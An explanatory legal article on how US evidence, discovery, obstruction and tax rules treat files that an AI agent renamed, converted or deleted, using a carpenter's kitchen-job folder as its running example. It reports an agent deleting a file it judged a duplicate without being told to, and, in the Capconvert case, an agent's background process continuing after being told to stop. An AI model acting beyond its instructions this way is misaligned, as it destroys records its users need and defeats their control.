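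The party offering a record can sometimes use a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902 allows this for business records (paragraph 11), for the output of an electronic process that produces accurate results (13), and for data copied from a device or file (14). Paragraph 14 requires "a process of digital identification", which in practice usually means comparing hashes. In each case, a qualified person must sign the certificate, and the party offering the record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material.

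The carpenter didn't record any hashes in 2025. But if the carpenter emailed quote.pdf to Ortega that year, the attachment in the sent mail should still match the file now called Kitchen Quote.pdf, and an expert could certify that the two are identical. An expert couldn't do the same for the converted email, because conversion changed the file and it can't match any earlier copy.

### Business records

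The next objection is hearsay. A statement is hearsay if somebody made it outside the trial and a party offers it to prove that it is true. The timber receipt is hearsay if the carpenter uses it to prove that the yard charged $1,860. Ortega's emails are not hearsay when the carpenter offers them against Ortega. For most of the other files, the carpenter would rely on Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, which covers sole traders as well as companies.

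The standard of proof is higher here than for authentication. The judge must find that the facts making the document admissible are more likely than not true, whereas for authentication it is enough that a jury could find the facts. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) notes that the Supreme Court set this standard in 1987 and recommends writing it into Rule 104. According to U.S. Courts (2026), the committee that oversees Furman's approved the change for public comment in August 2026.

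The exception has five elements. The table applies them to the carpenter's mileage note and to a log that an agent might compile in 2026 from a dozen scattered notes:

| Element of Rule 803(6) | The mileage note from 2025 | The agent's log from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information, at or near the time | Yes, if the carpenter wrote it soon after the trips | Not the log itself, though the notes behind it may qualify |
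| The business kept it in the course of regular activity | Yes | Perhaps, from 2026 onwards |
| Making such records was a regular practice | Yes, if the carpenter usually logged miles | Doubtful for a one-off request |
| A custodian, another qualified witness or a certificate shows all this | The carpenter can testify | The carpenter can describe the request, but perhaps not what the agent did |
| The opponent doesn't show that the source or preparation is untrustworthy | Nothing obvious to attack | The opponent can ask how anyone checked the agent's copying |

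The last element covers the source of the information and the "method or circumstances of preparation". Renaming a receipt in 2026 wasn't part of preparing it in 2025, so Ortega would struggle to use the rename here. If an agent rewrites a document, however, the rewriting counts as preparation.

The timber receipt is also complicated because the yard made it and the carpenter only kept it. Some courts let a business treat another firm's document as its own record if the business relied on it in its work. Storing the receipt in the job folder is modest evidence of reliance, but that evidence gets weaker if a later clean-up moves every job's receipts into one Images folder. The carpenter could avoid the problem by asking the yard for a certificate.

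*In re Vinhnee* (2005) shows how demanding a court can be about the custodian's evidence. American Express asked a bankruptcy court to rule that a customer still owed his credit card debts. Although the customer didn't appear at the trial, the judge refused to admit the company's electronic billing records. An appeals panel agreed, because the company hadn't shown how its systems protected the records from later changes. The panel thought it important to know who could get into the database, how the company logged changes, and what backups and audits it had.

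Few laptop owners could answer those questions. After the tidying, the carpenter would also have to admit that software had changed the folder without listing its changes. The carpenter could still honestly certify how the records were made and kept in 2025, but not everything that has happened to them since.

Many courts accept computer records with much less proof than *Vinhnee* required, and most of the rule's elements concern how a record was made, not where it is stored now. The lenient view seems clearly better for files that an agent only renamed or moved. The strict view is more persuasive when an agent has rewritten a file, because nobody can swear from memory that the text is the same.

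Certificates also go wrong for ordinary reasons. Furman reports that federal prosecutors recently failed to prove that people were members of Indian tribes because the tribal records they offered didn't meet the business records exception. The public defenders' representatives replied that a proper certificate is relatively simple and blamed the Justice Department, but a carpenter without a lawyer could make the same kind of mistake.

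### Proving something from a gap in the files

Rule 803(7) allows a party to prove that something didn't happen by showing there is no record of it. The business must have regularly kept records of such things, and the opponent can again point to signs of untrustworthiness.

Suppose the carpenter moved a receipt into "paid" whenever a client reimbursed it. The timber receipt's absence from that subfolder would then be evidence that Ortega never paid for the timber. The agent put both receipts in Images, so their locations no longer show which one was reimbursed. The carpenter can still describe the habit in court, but without the original filing to support it, the description is only testimony from someone who wants the money.

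The rule also depends on the folder being complete. If Ortega claims that the carpenter gave a written five-year guarantee, the carpenter can reply that the folder doesn't contain one. Ortega's lawyer will ask whether anything has deleted files from that folder. The truthful answer is yes, and without an earlier list of the folder's contents, the carpenter can't show that the agent deleted only the revised quote. So deleting one file weakens every later argument that relies on a document's absence, even if the argument has nothing to do with the deleted file.

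### Originals, and the deleted quote

To prove a document's contents, a party must normally produce the original. Converted files can meet this requirement because Rule 1001 counts any printout or other readable output of electronic information as an original if it accurately reflects the information. A PDF of an email can therefore be an "original" in court even though an archivist would call it a derivative. Duplicates are also admissible unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the duplicate would be unfair.

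The worktop email would probably be admitted on that basis. But if Ortega denies sending it, the carpenter has to show that the PDF is accurate. The hidden headers and cryptographic signature that could have settled this were lost with the original.

The deleted quote falls under Rule 1004. When all the originals are lost or destroyed, a party can use other evidence of their contents, unless that party lost or destroyed them in bad faith. Someone who clicked "Allow" on a prompt about one duplicate file probably didn't act in bad faith, so the carpenter could describe the revised quote from memory. Whether a court might still impose sanctions for the loss is a separate question.

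If Ortega produces a cheaper quote and the carpenter says it isn't the one in the folder, the jury decides the dispute under Rule 1008. Jurors decide whether a disputed document ever existed, whether the one produced at trial is the original, and whether other evidence accurately reflects its contents. The carpenter could easily lose even though no rule has excluded any of the carpenter's evidence, because that evidence is only memory and Ortega has a document.

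A judge might also have admitted the words "do not use" in the old filename as evidence that the carpenter had decided against the revised quote. The words were the carpenter's own statement, which is ordinarily hearsay when the carpenter offers it, but Rule 803(3) makes an exception for statements of what a person intends or plans when making them.

### An agent's summary of the job

Suppose the carpenter also asks the agent for a two-page summary of the Ortega job and wants to show it to the jury. Rule 1006 allows a summary as evidence of what the underlying documents say, but only if those documents are admissible and too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. A summary of 900 supplier invoices might qualify, but a summary of seven files clearly wouldn't.

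The December 2024 amendment made clear that such a summary is itself evidence, whether or not anyone has introduced the underlying documents. The party offering it must still make the originals or duplicates available for the other side to examine or copy. If an agent wrote the summary and then deleted the invoices to save space, the carpenter couldn't meet that condition. A summary that only helps explain other evidence falls under the new Rule 107, which covers illustrative aids such as charts drawn on a board.

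The summary isn't a good business record either. A model wrote it in 2026 about events in 2025, so it wasn't made at or near the time of those events by someone with knowledge of them.

An AI agent's output may not be hearsay, because the rules define a statement as a person's assertion and a model isn't a person. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) prints the abstract of a forthcoming article in which Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University calls this a gap. No evidence rule would squarely prevent a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had named the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would then need an exception to be admitted, as a person's hearsay statements do. Furman reports the opposing view that hearsay law addresses a problem that cross-examination solves, and that nobody can cross-examine a model.

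Ortega might also want to use the summary. If the carpenter sends it to Ortega as an accurate account of the job, the carpenter has adopted it, and Ortega can probably offer its mistakes as the carpenter's own statements.

### When tidying looks like tampering

Worry about AI fakes could lead courts to look more closely at a file's history. Furman's committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for claims that an item of evidence was fabricated with generative AI. The party challenging the item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Under the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough.

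Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, lists eight facts that Capra proposed in September 2026 as possible support for a challenge:

- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- no native file (the file in its first format) when the proponent offers a derivative
- gaps in custody that create a chance to tamper
- audio and synchronization glitches
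- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

The worktop email could match five of them even if nobody acted dishonestly. Its headers are missing, the native file is gone, and the PDF has a 2026 creation date although the email is from 2025. An AI agent handled the folder unsupervised, which creates a gap in custody and a known use of AI. If Ortega said the message wasn't in the other mailbox, the email would match a sixth.

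These facts would also be true of thousands of folders that contain no fabricated records, so a sensible judge shouldn't treat them alone as proof of fabrication. Challenges of this kind also seem rare. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. But lawyers are already learning to look for these signs. FindLaw advises them to keep native files and to check the other side's exhibits for missing source files and unexplained gaps in custody.

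Courts haven't agreed on how much proof of authenticity to require. The minutes attached to Furman's report describe a New York appeals court that excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake. The dissent objected that this shifted the burden of proof. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video, even though the challenge to its authenticity was credible.

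### Proposed Rule 707

A second proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that openly comes from AI. When a human expert testifies, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. A party might avoid that test by offering a program's output through a witness who only ran the program. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to the output.

In June 2025 the judiciary voted to publish a draft rule on AI evidence for comment, with only the Justice Department opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). Some commenters said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that AI output was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the draft's term "machine-generated" too broad.

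On 7 May 2026 the evidence committee rewrote the draft rule to refer to "artificial intelligence", to require notice, and to require an expert in all but exceptional circumstances. It then decided to consult technical experts that autumn before taking the rule further. In June the supervising committee received the rule for information only.

The autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. The prospects for new rules look poor. Bellin writes that the proposed federal rule didn't survive its comment period, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. The redraft would also need another round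 of public comment. If the committees published it in August 2027, it probably couldn't take effect before December 2029, so the existing rules will govern most folders that agents are reorganizing now.

Even if adopted, Rule 707 would rarely apply to a file that an agent had only moved. The draft's definition of AI is broad enough to cover a file agent, since it includes systems that make decisions influencing "virtual environments". But the rule covers only evidence that is itself a product of AI and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The photograph of the timber receipt meets neither condition, because it was taken with a phone and reading a price doesn't require an expert.

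An agent's analysis is different. Suppose the receipts from 40 jobs are in one Images folder and the carpenter asks an agent to list the ones from the Ortega job. The agent infers the list from dates, prices and types of timber, and a forensic accountant who drew the same inference would testify as an expert. *AI in the Courtroom*, an article from the law firm Steptoe, gives an AI-driven forensic accounting report as an example of what the rule would cover. If the rule covered the list, the carpenter would need an expert to defend it, even though the original folder had already shown which receipts belonged to the job.

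The rule may or may not cover a summary. A bookkeeper needs no special expertise to report that an email mentions $280, but might need some to conclude that a design change caused the overrun. For output the rule covers, according to the draft note, judges should look at what records the system keeps, what is deleted, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result.

### The European presumption

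European Union law gives documents in a "qualified" electronic archive a presumption of integrity and origin for as long as the provider preserves them. The American rules offer no such presumption. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which amended the Union's law on electronic identification and trust services, created these archiving services and requires their providers to work under official supervision. Providers must also be able to automatically issue a signed report confirming that the presumption applies to a retrieved document.

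In the United States, the party offering records normally starts with a person who can testify or sign a certificate about those particular records. In Europe, a party that used a qualified archive starts with the presumption, and the opponent has to find a reason to doubt the document. A court can't reject documents from other electronic archives merely because they are electronic or because the service isn't qualified, but it doesn't have to presume that they are intact.

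Providers must protect documents against loss and alteration, except for changes to their medium or electronic format. A document can therefore keep its "integrity" under the presumption even if a conversion changes its hash.

The presumption also begins only when the archive receives the documents. If the carpenter let an agent tidy the folder and deposited the result, the law would presume that the archive had kept the tidied version intact. That wouldn't bring back the revised quote or show which receipt had been in "paid". The carpenter would have to deposit the seven files, along with a list of their names and folders, before the agent tidied them.

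## When does tidying files count as destroying evidence?

Losing the revised quote may weaken the carpenter's case, but the loss isn't misconduct in itself. People are generally free to throw away their own papers. Deleting a file counts as spoliation (the legal term for losing, destroying or altering evidence) only if the person had a duty to keep it. So a great deal depends on when the agent tidied the folder.

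### The duty to preserve

In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence comes from case law rather than a written rule. *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, quotes a common version of the test. The duty arises when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to future litigation. It can therefore begin long before anyone sues.

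Suppose Ortega pays in full and recommends the carpenter to a neighbour. If the agent tidies the folder a month later, the carpenter has no reason to expect a lawsuit and can delete the quote. If Ortega has already written that a lawyer is looking at the bill, the duty has begun. It's harder to say what happens if Ortega grumbles about the price and then goes quiet. Most complaints about bills never reach a court, but the judge will be looking back from one that did. (Tax law separately requires businesses to keep some records whether or not anyone expects a dispute.)

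Once the duty begins, an organization normally issues a legal hold, an instruction to keep everything relevant and to switch off any routine that would delete it. Holds usually apply to named people, called custodians, so they can miss people whose files matter. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* describes a case in which 20 custodians lost some or all of their data. The company never put some of them on the hold and added others late. Several had been on a hold for an earlier matter. When that matter ended, a two-year retention policy resumed and deleted their older files before the company added them to the new hold.

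A carpenter who works alone doesn't need a formal notice but does need to stop the deletions. An agent scheduled to clear out a folder every Friday will keep deleting files after the letter from Ortega's lawyer arrives unless somebody turns it off.

### Rule 37(e), question by question

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure tells judges what they may do when a party loses electronic information. It doesn't create the duty to preserve, as Grimm (2015) notes, but only sets the consequences of breaching it. A judge works through up to five questions:

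| Question | If the answer is no | The revised quote |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party have to keep the information because of current or expected litigation? | No sanction | Depends on whether Ortega had threatened to sue |
| Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps? | No sanction | Probably yes, if the carpenter had no backup and didn't compare the quotes |
| Is it impossible to restore or replace? | No sanction | No, if Ortega has a copy |
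| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | No measures to cure the harm | Perhaps, if the quote had a lower price |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of it? | No severe sanction | Nothing suggests so |

If the judge finds harm but no intent, the rule allows only measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge might let Ortega's lawyer tell the jury about the deletion, or make the carpenter pay for a search for another copy. A judge who finds intent can impose much harsher sanctions without a separate finding of harm. The judge can presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case in the other side's favour.

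The rule protects only the opposing party. The words "do not use" in the old filename would mostly have helped the carpenter, so losing them mainly hurts the carpenter and gives Ortega little to complain about.

The "reasonable steps" standard is forgiving as written. According to JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation*, the committee that wrote the rule made clear that the standard doesn't require perfection.

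Many people who have deleted things are cleared on the third question. In *Morton v. BCAP GDI 1, Inc*, a 2026 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Sherry Morton was about to sell a fitness company when she had an IT contractor copy a folder of about 400 gigabytes to an external drive and delete it from the company's shared storage, with the instruction "NO TICKET!" After the sale, the company had the contractor restore the folder. The buyer then accused Morton in court of taking company files, and a month or two later she smashed the drive with a hammer.

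The judge still refused sanctions under Rule 37(e) because the buyer hadn't proved that the information was gone. The buyer's consultant had compared hashes and found that 2,517 of the 2,959 files existed nowhere else in the company's storage, but the buyer couldn't explain how the consultant had hashed files that were supposedly lost. Because the drive was a physical object as well as a container for data, the judge could deal with it under the court's inherent authority, and agreed with the buyer that sanctions were appropriate there.

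*Morton* suggests that a backup is the best protection against a sanction for an agent's mistake, but leaves open what counts as restoring a reorganized folder. The rule covers "electronically stored information", which isn't limited to whole files, so Ortega's lawyer could argue that the folder name "paid" was information too. A backup that brought back seven files under new names wouldn't replace that folder name. The argument seems sound, though Ortega would still have to show that the name mattered.

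The intent requirement dates from 2015. Before that, several federal appeals courts had held that negligence alone could justify telling a jury to assume the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that the change covers only electronic information. If a firm has an agent file scans of its receipts and then shreds the paper, the older and sometimes harsher law still applies to the paper. The state court hearing Ortega's case would have its own rules, and some states punish careless losses more harshly.

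### Handing over files "as they are kept"

Besides keeping documents, parties have to hand over the ones the other side requests. Rule 34(b)(2)(E), reproduced in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, lets a party either hand documents over as the business ordinarily keeps them or sort and label them to match the categories in the request. The rule offers these options partly to stop parties from overwhelming their opponents with unsorted paper.

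Producing files as they are kept is usually much cheaper, because nobody has to match each document to a request. The law firm Sidley reports that the defendant in a 2024 case about hair relaxers produced 1,005 documents this way. The judge refused to make it produce them again sorted by request.

If an agent has reorganized a party's documents, the party may lose the option of producing them in a lawsuit as it ordinarily keeps them. Arnold & Porter's *Recent Decisions Limit Usual Course Production* (2009) describes a tribe's case against the US government, which had moved records from a local agency office to a central repository. The court held that once somebody had taken the documents out of the office's filing system and reorganized them, they were no longer "kept in the usual course of business", so the government had to organize and label them for the tribe.

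An agent does something similar when it sorts the papers from 40 kitchens into folders named PDFs, Images and Spreadsheets. If Ortega's lawyer then asked for everything about one job, the carpenter could no longer hand over a single folder. The carpenter would also have to prove that any folder handed over was arranged the way the business kept it, because a 2015 ruling summarized by eDiscovery Law puts that burden on the party producing the documents.

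One could reasonably reply that the government had put its records into storage, whereas the carpenter may use the new folders every day. After a year of work, the agent's arrangement is how the business keeps its files, and an archivist might even call it the original order. This reply is much weaker if the agent sorted the files after the lawyer's request arrived.

Courts also disagree about whether this part of the rule applies to electronic files at all. Berman (2025), in *Document Correlation*, describes an October 2025 Maryland decision as the latest in a "long simmering dispute". Another part of the rule lets a party produce electronic files in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in any "reasonably usable" form, and some judges think that is enough. In a court that takes this view, re-sorting the files does the carpenter less harm.

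### When it becomes a crime

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, makes it a crime to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or a bankruptcy case. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, the maximum sentence is 20 years. The statute covers a tax examination by the Internal Revenue Service but not a private dispute over a kitchen.

The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction, requires prosecutors to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record and intended to impede, obstruct or influence an actual or contemplated investigation. A carpenter who typed "tidy this up" and lost a quote did not knowingly destroy it or intend to obstruct an investigation.

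Because of the word "contemplated", the statute can apply before any federal investigation has begun (Biros, 2011). So if the carpenter expects questions about unreported cash jobs and tells an agent to "clean up anything about cash before the IRS writes", the carpenter has the intent the statute describes. Using an agent wouldn't protect the carpenter much, since federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Even renaming a folder called "cash jobs 2025" to hide it from an examiner could count as concealing a record.

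The Department of Justice (2026) took a similar line in guidance for prosecutors announced on 3 December, which mainly concerns companies' compliance programs. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself create criminal liability, but wilful blindness can matter. A manager who suspects that an agent is deleting records an investigator will want, and deliberately avoids checking, could risk criminal liability.

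### Is the agent's deletion the user's fault?

The agent proposed deleting the revised quote without being told to, and on a more permissive setting it could have deleted the file without asking. As of early December 2026, no known ruling applies Rule 37(e) to files an AI agent deleted. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidance on electronic evidence judges often follow, does not seem to have published guidance on file agents. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026) reports that the Conference's working group on electronic documents was still holding a panel called "Where Do We Go From Here?" in April.

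The nearest precedents are cases about automatic deletion, where software also removes files that nobody chose individually. Between 2006 and 2015, an earlier version of Rule 37(e) protected parties who lost information through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. That might have covered an agent's weekly clean-up. The rule's drafters replaced this protection because they thought it inadequate for the growing volume of data, according to their note, reproduced by e-Discovery Team.

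Judges now look at what a party did about software that deletes its files. In a July 2026 case, an Illinois federal court found that an insurer committed intentional spoliation by failing to suspend its automatic deletion policies, according to Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026). A New York court was more lenient with a company that placed employees under a litigation hold three days after their data was lost. Sidley's *September's Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2024) reports that the court imposed sanctions but found no intent to deprive the other side of the evidence, because the company had credible explanations for the delay.

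Intent is harder to prove when an agent deletes files than when a retention policy does, because someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not expect it to delete anything, whereas someone who leaves a two-year policy running knows what it will delete. The agent's user may still look careless, since vendors warn that agents can delete files and misread instructions.

Agency law supports the same conclusion. An employer is usually responsible for what employees do as part of their job. An AI model can't be an agent in that sense because it isn't a legal person, and the court in *Warner* described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons" (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). But if the AI agent is a tool, the user can't shift the blame to it, because the user deleted the file with it or at least chose a tool that could delete it.

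The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, lets programs called "electronic agents" form binding contracts even if no person reviews what they do. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person it binds, but it doesn't define when an action is attributable. Both statutes cover transactions, so they offer at most an analogy for lost evidence.

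Two 2026 rulings address AI agents directly, though neither involves deleted evidence. In one, *Capconvert v. Brown*, a court had barred a man from using AI agents built with his former employer's information. He said he had told his agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (its scheduled jobs), but a background process kept using the data. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge found he had violated the order and said his distinction between himself and his agent "rings hollow".

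The other ruling, in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, is only days old. A court order required Alan Tillman to certify certain safeguards before submitting Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. He kept the files on his own drive, let OpenAI's Codex read them there, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge in Kansas held on 2 December that giving the agent access to the folder counted as submitting the files. Either side can still file objections to the ruling with the district judge.

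Both men were under explicit court orders, which are stricter than a duty to take reasonable steps. But the judges in both cases first considered what the person had allowed the agent to do, and a court applying Rule 37(e) would probably do the same. If the carpenter expected a lawsuit and gave an agent unrestricted access to the only copy of the folder, that looks like a failure to take reasonable steps. It looks more like bad luck if the carpenter had made a backup and the agent somehow damaged that as well.

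A user who only told the agent not to delete anything falls somewhere in between. An instruction counts as a step, and the rule doesn't require perfection. But Brown's instruction didn't protect him, and agents are known to lose instructions during long sessions. Removing the agent's access to the folder is safer and takes little extra effort.

### Prompts and logs as evidence

If Ortega accuses the carpenter of deleting the quote on purpose, the most useful evidence may be the instruction the carpenter typed to the agent. "Tidy this up" supports an innocent explanation, while "get rid of the cheaper quote" would be close to a confession. The log might also show that the agent proposed the deletion and called the file a duplicate.

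Prompts and chat histories have begun to come up in court cases. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, notes that the record in *Capconvert* includes what is apparently a prompt to an AI agent. In *Miller*, the judge suspected that lawyer Gregory Harp had used ChatGPT to write a brief containing invented quotations, and on 20 April 2026 ordered him to produce his chat history. Three days later Harp cancelled his account. He would have kept access until the day after the deadline, but he asked for a $5.27 refund for the remaining week. The judge found bad faith and inferred that the missing chats would have shown ChatGPT inventing the quotations.

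The largest dispute over AI logs is the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and days later the court refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The order covered chats that users had marked for deletion. A district judge upheld the order in June, as Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*.

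The order didn't last. On 9 October the magistrate judge signed an agreement under which OpenAI's duty to keep new logs had ended on 26 September, TechRound reports. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, and the publishers went on to get a good deal of log data:

- In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A district judge affirmed this in January.
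- In March 2026 it ordered another 88 million and put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).
- In July the publishers asked for sanctions again, accusing OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. No ruling on that request has come to light.

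A California judge issued a similar order that month, telling Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million Claude prompts and outputs in a case about song lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026).

These orders bind AI companies that are themselves being sued, so OpenAI or Anthropic may not still have the carpenter's session when Ortega sues. Many AI services delete chats after a short default period. Bush's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* treats this as a serious risk for organizations that don't suspend the deletion. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) points out that an ordinary hold may not preserve the prompts, because it requires employees to keep their files but the prompts are stored inside the tool. The carpenter would have to save the session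 separately.

Some companies have their AI provider store no prompts or outputs, often for privacy. The Justice Department's memo tells prosecutors to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the AI did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, says the memo creates no new duty to keep such records.

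The other side can't always see the prompts. American law protects "work product", material that a party prepares for litigation, and Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* reports that this can include AI-assisted work by people without a lawyer. The protection probably covers an exchange in which the carpenter asks a model which emails best support the case against Ortega, but almost certainly not a request to "tidy this up" typed months before anyone mentioned a lawyer.

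## What do tax authorities require when records are moved, converted or replaced?

The duty to keep tax records always applies, unlike the duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit, which begins only when someone should expect one. Section 6001 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main US tax statute, requires everyone who owes federal tax to keep whatever records the government prescribes. The regulations require a business to keep enough records to establish its income and deductions, have them ready for inspection at all times, and retain them for as long as they could matter to a tax question.

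The taxpayer usually has to prove the deductions too. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disallows one, a court presumes at first that the IRS is right. The U.S. Tax Court's *Brown v. Comm'r* (2016) explains that the burden of proof moves to the IRS only if the taxpayer produces credible evidence, has followed the record-keeping rules and has cooperated with reasonable requests. Someone whose records are missing will struggle to meet any of these conditions, so the burden will probably stay with them.

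Receipts, canceled checks or bills are generally enough, according to the IRS, but car and travel expenses need additional evidence.

### Storing records electronically

The main American rules on scanned and converted records are in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 97-22* (1997), a revenue procedure, or published statement of how the IRS will apply the law. They cover taxpayers who scan paper records or transfer computer records to a storage system, and they give optical disks as an example. The IRS still uses these rules. According to PRIA's *IRS Reviews Rules for Keeping Digital Tax Records* (2026), it asked for comments in March 2026 on the paperwork they cause and estimated that they affect 50,000 taxpayers. The 1997 text gives the same figure, although people can now photograph receipts with their phones.

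A folder of photographed receipts seems to fall within the definition of an electronic storage system. The table compares the main requirements with the Ortega folder after the agent tidied it:

| Requirement | The tidied folder |
|---|---|
| An accurate and complete transfer from the original | Met for the receipts, since the agent didn't alter the photographs |
| Reasonable controls to prevent and detect unauthorized changes and deletions | Weak, because nothing would reveal a missing file |
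| An index that works about as well as a reasonable paper filing system | Probably met, and the clearer names may help |
| Copies in which a reader can identify every letter and numeral quickly and with certainty | Met, if the photographs were sharp to begin with |
| Cross-references that provide a trail between the ledger and each source document | Broken, if the ledger uses the old filenames |
| A complete description of the system and its procedures | Missing, unless the carpenter wrote one |

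Cross-references are the easiest of these to break by accident. Suppose the carpenter's ledger has the entry "timber, $1,860, IMG_2043". The agent renamed that photograph Timber Receipt.jpg, so the ledger now refers to a file that doesn't exist. An examiner could match this receipt by its amount, but that gets harder with 900 receipts, several for the same price. The IRS suggests giving each document a unique number and keeping a separate database of descriptions, though it accepts other methods that work equally well.

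The index also needs protection from unauthorized changes. On a laptop with no other catalogue, file names and folders serve as the index, so an agent that renames files changes the index.

The legibility standard matters if an agent shrinks photographs to save space. A smaller image may be enough to remind someone of a purchase but leave a reader unsure whether a digit is a 3 or an 8.

American tax law allows taxpayers to discard original records, including original computer files in most cases, once they have tested that their storage system reproduces records properly and set up procedures to make sure it continues to. Few sole traders who photograph a receipt and throw it away have done either. Keeping the paper is a good precaution, because the IRS says its penalties may not apply to someone with a deficient storage system who still has the original records.

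An agent can help a taxpayer comply by converting old accounting files to a readable format, because the IRS treats stored records as destroyed if the taxpayer no longer has the hardware and software to produce them. The taxpayer still has to show that the conversion was accurate and complete, which is difficult if the agent deleted the old files without checking the conversion first.

### Accounting data

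Separate rules cover data meant for a computer to process, such as the contents of an accounting database. They don't cover scans of paper. The IRS's *Revenue Procedure 98-25* (1998) applies to businesses with assets of at least $10 million, but a smaller business must also comply if any of these is true:

- Some of the information it has to keep exists only as computer data and not in its paper books.
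- It used a computer for calculations that nobody could reasonably check without one.
- The IRS has told it to keep the data.

A sole trader who keeps accounts only in bookkeeping software can fall under rules that people usually associate with large companies. The data must contain enough detail to identify individual transactions and their source documents, and the totals must agree with the books and the tax return.

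The business must also keep an explanation of every code in the data. A small file that defines "M4" as materials for kitchens would look like clutter to many agents, but without it a column of codes may prove very little.

A business must be able to describe the processes that modify its records, the controls that prevent unauthorized changes, and the dates on which either changed. That description would presumably have to include any agent with permission to edit accounting data. If data is lost, damaged or incomplete, the business must promptly notify the IRS and propose a plan to restore it, which few people are likely to think of when an agent loses a spreadsheet.

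### How long to keep records

Taxpayers must keep accounting data at least until the IRS can no longer assess more tax for the year the data covers. That is normally three years after they file the return, or six if the return omitted more than a quarter of gross income. If the return was fraudulent or the taxpayer never filed one, the IRS can assess tax at any time. If the carpenter filed the 2025 return on time in April 2026, the IRS would normally have until April 2029.

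Some papers matter for much longer, such as those for a workshop the carpenter may eventually sell or for losses carried forward from earlier years. The Tax Adviser's *Expenses that could have been substantiated not allowed* describes the case of Patricia and Anthony Anderson, whose 2010 return included a loss from 2005. The Tax Court disallowed it, partly because the Andersons couldn't show they hadn't already used it up between 2006 and 2009. An agent told to delete everything more than three years old could easily delete the papers needed to settle such a question.

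### When a court will estimate

In the early 1920s, the theatrical producer George M. Cohan spent heavily on travel and on entertaining actors, employees and drama critics, but kept no record of the expenses. He estimated that they came to $55,000 over two and a half years. The Board of Tax Appeals allowed him no deduction because it couldn't tell how much he had spent.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed with the Board of Tax Appeals in *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930). Judge Learned Hand wrote that because the Board had accepted that Cohan spent substantial sums, it had to estimate the amount. The estimate could be low, since Cohan himself had caused the vagueness. Tax lawyers call this the Cohan rule.

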